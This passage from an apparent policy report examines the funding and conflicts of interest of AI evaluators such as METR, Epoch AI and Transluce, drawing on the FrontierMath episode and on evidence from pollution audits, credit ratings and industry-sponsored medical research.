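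The number of donors is a poor guide to this risk. Suppose the other 60% of the income comes from twelve donors who give 5% each. The evaluator can truthfully say that it has thirteen donors. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the shares:

H = 0.4² + 12 × 0.05² = 0.19.

Dividing 1 by H gives an effective number of about 5.3 donors, so the thirteen donors spread the income about as well as five equal ones would. If four of the small donors follow the same adviser as the large one, the five can be counted as a single donor providing 60% of the income. H then rises to 0.38, and the effective number of donors falls to 2.6. If that adviser loses interest in AI testing, the runway is 10 months instead of 15.

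An evaluator can also lose money it has already received when a donor collapses. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which then housed METR's predecessor, said it would return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation because the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. The evaluation project survived. If the evaluator in the example lost its 40% donor and also had to return $1.25 million, its runway would fall from 15 months to about 12.

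### Donors whose wealth rises with AI companies

Some people who fund AI safety work became rich, or richer, by investing in AI. One is Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021, when Anthropic was looking for its first investors, and the investment has since made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). At least one documented METR donor therefore has a large financial interest in a company METR assesses.

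Even with all the matching pledges, the sum came to only $548,000, or 4% of METR's income in 2024. But a reader could easily miss the connection to Tallinn, because METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations and does not name him. METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies does not cover investors.

Moskovitz and Tuna have a larger stake in Anthropic, but their connection to METR is less certain. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the couple invested early in Anthropic and moved their shares to a non-profit in early 2025. The shares are now worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman would not name the non-profit, so the report does not show whether Good Ventures holds them.

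METR's list of supporters does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so they may still be among them. Their documented funding went to other organisations: $10 million to RAND, METR's partner in Canary, $22.7 million to Epoch AI and an undisclosed amount to AVERI. The couple's fortune has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

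Moving the shares means that the couple will not profit personally from selling them, but their philanthropy is still tied to Anthropic's success, because the non-profit will have more to give if the shares rise. A 1% fall in the share price would take $20 million off a $2 billion holding, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI. An evaluator whose report caused such a fall would reduce the wealth that might support its field.

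The donors' financial interest is a reason for concern about incentives, but it isn't evidence that they want gentle reports. Moskovitz, who used to attend Anthropic's board meetings without a vote, has said publicly that the company "should slow down and stop racing". A donor with those views might welcome a damaging finding. But outsiders can check donors' financial interests more easily than their motives, and other investors may disagree with him.

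Relying on wealth tied to AI also creates a funding risk, separate from the risk of bias. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) adds that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, and that the value of Anthropic's charitable plans depends on its share price.

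Donors who all hold AI shares would lose money at the same time if those shares fell, so an evaluator should group them when it works out its runway, just as it would group donors who follow one adviser. It should also leave pledged shares out of its budget until it can sell them.

The possible donations are large enough to change who pays for testing. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that wealth from leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. One-thousandth of that would be $37 million, more than four times METR's spending in 2024. Semafor describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to become one of the two main channels for the new money. Evaluators that rely on Coefficient Giving could then depend on Anthropic's share price even if they accept no gifts from Anthropic's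 staff.

### The criticism that evaluators belong to the same circle

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman looked at these connections across the field in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), a 28 November response to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedding evaluators inside AI companies. The letter calls for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and Bak-Coleman asked whether the forum's own twelve members would qualify.

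Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, which in turn fund evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and before that was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled fund supports METR. Bak-Coleman doubts that placing a charity between an investor and an evaluator removes the investor's influence. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on money from a charity with ties to oil.

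Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, based on whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after learning of a conflict. METR wrote the test for conflicts among staff working on a particular assessment. He applies it much more strictly by extending it to donors and to a whole group of organisations, though either kind of conflict could affect the public's trust.

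Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether the public can reasonably trust the arrangement, so it does not depend on showing that a donor changed a finding, and he does not show this. But a map of connections gives little idea of how much each one matters. Tallinn's grant to METR and the 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue that came from Anthropic employees both link AI wealth to an evaluator, though the second would be much harder for the evaluator to lose.

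Some people with power over who gets to test AI have doubts too. In September 2026, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives saw existing safety and testing groups as too close to the leading AI companies. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, which added to the impression. This complaint implies that evaluators would understate the dangers of AI models to please the companies. The complaint about effective altruism implies the opposite error, because an evaluator committed to the idea that AI may cause a catastrophe would be more likely to overstate the dangers.

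The alternatives under discussion have ties of their own. The White House favoured letting the industry police itself, and Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for paying clients. It is not clear that any of these would pass Bak-Coleman's test more easily than a non-profit with many donors.

METR's main answer is that it relies on "a wide range of independent donors". Its donor list partly supports this, because Pew, Packard and a British government institute are unlikely to share one outlook or withdraw at the same time. But the list doesn't give amounts, so outsiders cannot calculate how concentrated the income is. They could if METR published each large donor's share and named the original source of any money that came through a fund.

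A second reply is that donors have no editorial control, since an unrestricted gift gives them no right to approve reports. METR has published work that companies selling AI tools would not have chosen, such as its trial showing that programmers overrate these tools. But donors can have influence without a contractual right to it, because an evaluator that hopes for another grant may try to guess what they would like. The runway table gives a rough idea of how strong that temptation is. An evaluator that loses a 10% donor has five years to replace the money, but one that loses a 40% donor has only 15 months.

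AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to judging what models can do. The shortage of experts explains why the ties exist, but it does not make them harmless. Brundage makes a more practical proposal, that AI audit teams combine people from safety non-profits with accountants, cybersecurity testers and academics. These teams would still have the specialists they need, but most of their members would have built their careers elsewhere.

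Sharing origins with a company does not guarantee loyalty to it either. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it. The split is evidence against the idea that everyone in the circle will protect the company, but it is weaker evidence against the concern that they all worry about the same risks.

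### Influence over which risks get studied

A donor can influence an evaluator's findings, or only its choice of subject. Influence on findings would usually involve a donor's financial interest, as when an evaluator softens a report because a donor owns shares in the company whose model it tested. Outsiders can look for this by comparing results on the same model from evaluators with different donors, or by asking whether an evaluator has kept results unpublished.

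Donors' influence over which subjects are studied is harder to detect, because every published result may be correct. METR concentrates on loss of control, and in Canary, RAND mainly studies deliberate misuse. Donors did not have to push either organisation towards these subjects. METR was already working on catastrophic risks when it was ARC Evals, and donors who shared that concern helped it grow. An equally capable group with a different concern might have stayed small or never started, and nobody can compare published reports with the ones it never wrote.

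Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often models introduce security flaws into software or how much their answers vary with the wording of a request. Syphard's firm sells evaluations, so he has a reason to find fault with existing ones. Still, both gaps matter to ordinary users, and a field focused on catastrophic risks could easily overlook them.

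Having more donors protects an evaluator's income but may not widen the range of risks it tests for. If ten donors each give 10% and all of them care mainly about losing control of AI, the Herfindahl index is as low as it can be for ten donors, and the evaluator can lose any one of them and last five years on the reserves in the example. It will still have little reason to test for discrimination or bad medical advice. A donor who wants those risks covered would probably achieve more by funding a second evaluator than by joining METR's donors.

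## Taking payment from the companies being tested

Donors mostly receive free publications, but a company that pays for a test can sign a contract that gives it ownership of the questions, copies of the answers or control over what the evaluator tells the public. OpenAI got some of each when it paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a test that Epoch AI also uses to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals.

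### How OpenAI came to pay for FrontierMath

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It also received the solutions, except those to a planned set of 50 problems.

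More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems and agreed to keep them confidential. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying. Most expected only Epoch AI to use their work, according to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's role. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI did not give it until the run-up to the launch of its o3 model the following month.

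On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch AI had not yet disclosed that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

Those facts came out in January 2025, after the forum post. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said OpenAI should reveal whether it had trained o3 on the problems, directly or indirectly. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised for the secrecy and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the problems for training. OpenAI has denied using them to guide the development of o3.

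The denial matters as much as the agreement on training, because a company can keep a promise not to train on a test and still benefit from owning it. It can try each experimental version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score.

### Whether OpenAI's access raised its scores

OpenAI produced the 25.2% figure itself. Epoch AI could not reproduce it, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). By September 2025, nine months after the announcement, the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was GPT-5's 24.83%.

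The gap could have innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have given o3 better software or more computing power. OpenAI also used an earlier version of the test, with 180 problems to Epoch AI's 290. But nobody outside OpenAI could check these explanations when the company announced the result.

Epoch AI's answer was a held-out set of problems whose solutions the developer has not seen. If a model does much better on the problems its developer could study than on the held-out ones, the developer has probably fitted the model to the test, deliberately or not. This set was still unfinished in January 2025. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

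A weakness of the plan was that OpenAI would see the questions in the held-out set, though not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer pointed out that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them. Its rivals could not do the same, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to show them the questions. Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently.

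For Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, Epoch AI later withheld some of the questions as well. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI has all 290 questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. The table compares the results for two later OpenAI models. The Tier 4 results for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

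| Model and part of the test | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. The held-out problems may simply have been easier. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten percentage points better where OpenAI had the solutions, but Epoch AI reports that this difference is not statistically significant. The standard error of a difference between two success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, measured on *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> problems, is roughly

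√( p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) / n<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) / n<sub>2</sub> ).

The standard error here is about 7.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a disadvantage of 5 points to an advantage of 25. A held-out set of 53 problems can expose gross cheating but would miss a moderate advantage. Even if Epoch AI had held out half of the 290 problems, the margin of error would have been about 11 points.

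A better check would compare the gap for OpenAI's models with the gap for other companies' models. Those companies have seen neither group of problems, so a gap in their models' scores would show how much the two groups differ in difficulty.

These results also concern models released long after o3, so they don't establish how OpenAI got 25.2% in 2024. And a held-out question is no longer entirely secret once an evaluator uses it. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website, which sent the questions to OpenAI's servers, so their secrecy now depends partly on how OpenAI handles the data.

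### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI admitted that it had not told the public or its mathematicians clearly enough about OpenAI's role. The contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such agreements without waiting to be asked. Its current results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it.

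Epoch AI now lists its paid work by client and year. It built FrontierMath for OpenAI in 2024–25 and did two more projects for the company in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and ran a small pilot of a new test for Anthropic in 2024. Before accepting a client, it asks whether it can publish the work and whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It makes some exceptions on publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects.

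Epoch AI's list gives the amount of almost every donation of $70,000 or more but no amounts for commissioned work, and it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. The list therefore shows that OpenAI is a repeat customer but not what share of Epoch AI's income comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, but it does not name the companies.

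The bigger change is in the terms of Epoch AI's next mathematics test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. For each problem, Epoch AI commissions a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot. The questions are public and nobody has the answers, so no sponsor can get the answers in advance.

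Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to help pay for the test. In *FrontierMath*, it promises to offer access on uniform terms and never exclusively. Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who proposed the problem if a solution passes. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner of the test, but OpenAI was the only buyer when it launched in July 2026. OpenAI therefore no longer controls the questions, but it was the only source of this income at launch. It could also use a verifier to check a model's attempts during development, which its rivals can do only if they also pay.

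### Contract terms that would have prevented the problems

The FrontierMath agreement shows which terms an evaluator should settle before accepting a company's money.

| Term | The FrontierMath agreement | What a better term would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI in public | Mathematicians joining, and readers trusting the test, without knowing who had paid for it |
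| Ownership | OpenAI owned the problems and could refuse to let others see them | One competitor having access that the others lacked |
| Access to answers | OpenAI had most solutions and made only a verbal promise not to train on them | Doubts about whether OpenAI had fitted o3 to the test |
| Held-out set | Unfinished when OpenAI announced o3, with the questions visible to OpenAI | A record score that nobody else could check |
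| Right to publish | Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results | Nothing, because this term already protected Epoch AI |

If Epoch AI had not had the right to publish, OpenAI could have stopped it from reporting results below 25.2%, leaving the public with only the company's own number.

Disclosure would have let mathematicians refuse the work and readers discount the score, but OpenAI would still have had an advantage over its rivals because it owned the problems and had the solutions. A written ban on using the problems in training or development would have given Epoch AI a legal claim if OpenAI broke it, but Epoch AI would still have struggled to detect a breach. Keeping the solutions from OpenAI would have made a breach much harder to commit.

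Ownership also affects who can check a test for mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the test. Any confidential test is hard for outsiders to check, but an evaluator that owns its problems can show them to reviewers of its choice. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems OpenAI owned.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

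FrontierMath shows how a paying company can gain an advantage, but one case is not enough to tell how often payment changes findings. The strongest evidence on that comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system already had several safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could take away the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

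These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and ran it for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
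- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also led plants to cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied). The worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest reductions.

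Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Differences in honesty between auditors do not easily explain this gap. The finding also weakens the argument of any evaluator that answers questions about its funding by pointing to the integrity of its staff.

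A simple inequality captures the auditor's incentives. Let *F* be the future income that a lenient report protects, *q* the chance that someone exposes it, and *D* what the auditor would then lose. A lenient report pays if

F > q × D.

Suppose an evaluator expects $2 million of further work from a company and would lose $5 million from other sources if someone exposed a softened report. The evaluator can expect to profit from softening the report unless the chance of exposure is above 40%. In Gujarat, random assignment and central payment left auditors with almost no future work to gain from leniency, the repeat measurements raised the chance of exposure, and the better fee may have given auditors more to lose.

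The researchers introduced all the parts except accuracy pay as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment mattered by itself. They argue that it would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. There is some evidence on two other parts, though it is weaker than the main finding because it does not come from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, and auditors who had recently had their work re-checked became more accurate even at plants that were still paying them directly.

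### Company-funded medical research

Medicine has much more data, but most of it comes from comparing existing studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

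The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and for the second as low quality. Companies may also choose to sponsor studies of their more promising products, which would produce some of the difference without any bias.

The reviewers found no difference between the two groups on most standard checks of study quality. Company-sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). They concluded that the usual checks cannot explain the bias. It could arise when a study is designed, for example if a company compares its drug with a weak alternative. Similar checks on an AI test would miss a sponsor's influence over its design.

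Newer data also support this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding.

Company-sponsored studies do not always favor the sponsor. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combines 49 animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. The company-sponsored studies found smaller benefits than the others. One possible reason is that a company wants accurate results when deciding whether to pay for human trials. An AI company may also want accurate results when it commissions a private test to decide whether a model is ready, but it has less reason to want them when it commissions a score for an advertisement.

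Even in the statin research, company-sponsored studies were more likely to draw favourable conclusions: 18 of 19 did, compared with 21 of 28 other studies. That difference could be due to chance, but Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies. Readers of a paid evaluation should therefore compare its summary with its numbers, which they can do only if the evaluator publishes both.

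### Credit ratings and Enron's auditor

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until the 1970s, investors paid for these ratings. Moody's and then Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the party being assessed chooses and pays its assessor.

Moody's began charging borrowers for bond ratings four years before S&P did, which makes it possible to study the effect of who pays (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). The published version of their paper, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compares both agencies' ratings of the same bonds. When Moody's charged borrowers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the borrower.

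Higher ratings could also be more accurate, if borrowers share more confidential information with an agency they have hired. Bonsall (2014) argues this about the same period in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, which found that after the switch, agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to those paid by investors. Both studies found that the ratings changed, but they explain the change differently. Bonsall's measure tests more directly whether the ratings were right.

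Later evidence is less favourable to issuer-pays. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify borrowers at risk of default. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers' risk more accurately. The agencies use different methods, so who pays them may explain only part of the difference. After the 2008 financial crisis, S&P and Moody's settled with the US government for inflating ratings of mortgage-backed securities (*Credit Rating Inflation*, 2025).

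Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so an honest but damaging audit would have put both fees at risk. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 set up a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients, but the audited company still pays its auditor. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

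Restrictions on other services matter for AI evaluators that sell consulting or data to the companies they rank, as Arena does. A company could threaten to cancel a large data contract over a bad result even if it pays nothing for the test itself.

### How far this evidence applies to AI evaluators

None of these studies is about AI evaluators. FrontierMath's held-out results are the closest to a direct check, but they cover only one sponsor and one test. They also measure whether the sponsor gained an advantage, not whether the evaluator softened its findings. A proper study could have several evaluators test the same model, some paid by its developer and some not, and compare their reports.

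The evidence above supports caution about fees from AI companies much more strongly than caution about donations from third parties. Gujarat's plants and the borrowers who hired S&P could take their business elsewhere after a bad report. A foundation that gives an evaluator an unrestricted grant is not itself being rated, even if it owns shares in an AI company.

The chance of exposure varies a lot between kinds of testing. If an evaluator inflates a public model's score, another evaluator can often run the same test and find the error. An unreleased model may have only one outside evaluator, and other outsiders can't repeat that evaluator's work. This makes *q* in the inequality above close to zero, so a fee is more dangerous for confidential risk assessments than for public rankings.

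Gujarat's reform would also be hard to copy in full. The researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year, all with the same basic qualifications. Few organisations can assess whether an advanced AI model might escape its developer's control, so random assignment would often select an evaluator without the right skills. Repeating a random fifth of the tests would be easier, at least for models that several evaluators can use.

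The Gujarat experiment shows that auditors report more honestly when the whole package of reforms replaces direct payment. But the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, and the plants in the new system did not pay for their audits. The experiment also did not test a fund that the plants pay into, which is closer to what most AI proposals would involve.

### The case for charging AI companies

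Fees can pay for tests that an evaluator could not otherwise afford. In April 2024, the year it built FrontierMath, Epoch AI received a general grant of $4.1 million from Coefficient Giving. A rough outside estimate puts the cost of FrontierMath at $400,000 to $2 million, which would have used up between a tenth and half of that grant. Without OpenAI's money, Epoch AI might have had to build a smaller test or give up other research.

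Charging companies also puts the cost on those who create the risk. When a foundation pays to test whether a company's model could help someone build a weapon, it spends charitable money on a risk created by a product the company hopes to profit from. Making the company pay seems fairer, but it can pay without choosing its own evaluator.

Supporters can also argue that fees are steadier than donations, because companies need tests for every new model while donors may lose interest. Epoch AI's record only partly supports this. OpenAI has commissioned work more than once, but Epoch AI lists only one year of paid work for xAI and one small pilot for Anthropic. A multi-year contract with a long notice period would make the income steadier and reduce a company's ability to punish a bad result.

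Other terms can reduce the incentive to please a client. If the company pays before the work begins, it can't withhold the fee when it dislikes the result. New York's attorney general obtained a similar commitment from credit rating agencies in 2008. The fee should also cover the full cost of the work. Gujarat's auditors competed on price until a typical fee no longer paid for the measurements. Similarly, an AI evaluator that underbids its rivals could run too few tests to find a dangerous ability.

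Finally, a disclosed fee may be better than a dependence that outsiders struggle to measure, such as METR's reliance on free tokens and model access. A fee has an exact amount, and a contract records what the company gets for it. Epoch AI already publishes the names of its larger clients. If it also published how much each one pays, readers could judge how much it depends on each client.

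## Deciding whose money to refuse and what to disclose

An evaluator with doubts about a source of money can refuse the money, or accept it and disclose the amount. METR mostly refuses, while Transluce mostly discloses. Neither approach removes every conflict of interest, because an evaluator's staff can also have friends or past jobs at AI companies, or hope to work at one later.

### METR's rule and Transluce's rule

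METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The phrase "at the direction of" covers donations that an employee chooses to make through a family foundation or charitable account, as wealthy people often do. It doesn't cover money an employee pays into a fund whose managers choose the recipients, so some of that money could reach METR without breaking the rule.

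Transluce's policy, last updated on 3 November 2026, allows it to accept money from AI companies and their employees and to sell them evaluations. No funder may control what Transluce publishes or put a subject off limits. Every year, Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that came from AI companies and from their employees. In 2025, 32% came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. If a company pays for an evaluation, Transluce must disclose this and require the company to do so too, including when the company uses the evaluation to satisfy a regulator. At the time of the update, Transluce had not done any paid evaluations.

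| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Refuses it | May accept it; received none in 2025 |
| Gifts from current employees | Refuses them, including gifts an employee directs | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue |
| Gifts from former employees | The published ban does not mention them | May accept them; the published share leaves them out |
| Free tokens and computing credits | Accepts them | May accept them; discloses them in research that uses them |
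| Staff with a financial interest in a tested company | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Keeps them out of the evaluation if the interest is significant |

If Transluce had followed METR's rule and refused gifts from AI company employees in 2025, it would have lost 38% of its revenue. Its other funders would have had to give 61% more to replace that money (0.38 / 0.62 ≈ 0.61). The rule will probably become more expensive in the spring of 2027, when many Anthropic employees can first sell or give away most of their shares.

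In return, METR's researchers can write about Anthropic without wondering how donors who work there will react, and readers don't have to decide how much company-linked money is too much. Transluce's researchers know that Anthropic employees supplied almost a third of their organisation's income. If the illustrative evaluator in the runway table lost 32% of its income after a damaging report, its reserves would last about 19 months.

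Transluce keeps that income and lets readers judge for themselves. Its policy also requires it to state, alongside an evaluation's results, whether it has received funding from the company concerned, its immediate competitors or their employees, so readers of a single report don't have to search for the yearly figures. But the percentages don't show how many people gave the money. If sixteen Anthropic employees gave 2% each, any one of them would be much easier to replace than a single employee giving 32%, and much less able to put pressure on Transluce.

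### Former employees, shares and free tokens

Both rules depend on whether a donor works for an AI company, which is a poor guide to whether the donor has a financial interest in it. Transluce counts donors as company employees only if they worked there when they gave. Suppose an Anthropic engineer leaves in March with $10 million of shares and donates $1 million in April. The engineer's interest in the share price has not changed, but Transluce would leave the gift out of its published figure, and METR could accept it under the wording of its ban.

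Employment is easier to check than wealth, which is probably why evaluators use it. They could still ask large donors to declare any substantial direct holding in a company the evaluator tests. This would cover former employees and investors without excluding someone who left an AI company with no shares.

Unlike Epoch AI, Transluce itself holds no shares in AI companies and no other assets tied directly to their value. Its definition of direct equity excludes diversified funds. Without that exclusion, almost anyone with a pension might count as an owner of AI shares.

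Free tokens don't count as income under either rule. METR's statement that it has not accepted funding from AI companies is accurate if "funding" means money, and METR discloses the tokens in the same sentence. Transluce explicitly defines funding as donations of money or revenue, so it could receive large amounts of free computing from a company and still report that 0% of its revenue came from that company. Neither METR's funding statement nor Transluce's policy gives a dollar value for this help.

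Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks companies to pay the market price for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as any separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. By contrast, Transluce's income from AI company employees consists entirely of gifts. Apollo's fees carry the same risk as those in pollution audits and credit ratings, where clients chose their own assessors.

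Some companies also define independence for the organisations that test them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more clearly than the operational one, because it relies on Anthropic for tokens and access.

### METR's test of what a reasonable outsider would think

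A ban on certain gifts does not cover conflicts of interest among staff, such as a researcher whose friend works at OpenAI. For these, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less, a test that Bak-Coleman extended to donors in his first post. METR writes down the full details of any potential conflicts and how the staff concerned contributed, then considers how an outsider would react if it published all of this.

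The test can cover ties that nobody thought to list, such as a friendship, an old consulting job or a dispute with a former employer. Its result also depends on what each person did. Few readers would trust an assessment of OpenAI less because a former OpenAI employee repaired a server during the work, but more might if that person had written the conclusions.

But METR can apply the test without publishing the full details. Its staff only imagine how the outsider would react, and people in a small field may come to regard their own arrangements as normal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a METR report which disclosed that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. METR evidently considered these ties acceptable if disclosed. Gyges points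 out that an accountant who has lived with or dated someone they audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and argues that METR would probably fail the accountants' standard.

The disclosure does not support quite such a strong conclusion, because "strong social ties" could mean anything from regular lunches to a shared home. It does show that METR and a critical outsider can apply the same test to the same facts and disagree. METR could reduce the guesswork by asking people outside the field, for example by showing a report to two groups of readers, giving only one group the details of the conflicts, and comparing how much each group trusts it.

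### What AEF-1 requires

METR's test lets an evaluator judge its own conflicts of interest. Under a shared standard, evaluators answer the same questions, so readers can compare evaluators. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. It covers independence, access and transparency.

Evaluators wrote their own standard. Transluce's *Governance* states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that its staff contributed to AEF-1. Evaluators know the practical problems, but they have an interest in a standard that their own organisations can meet.

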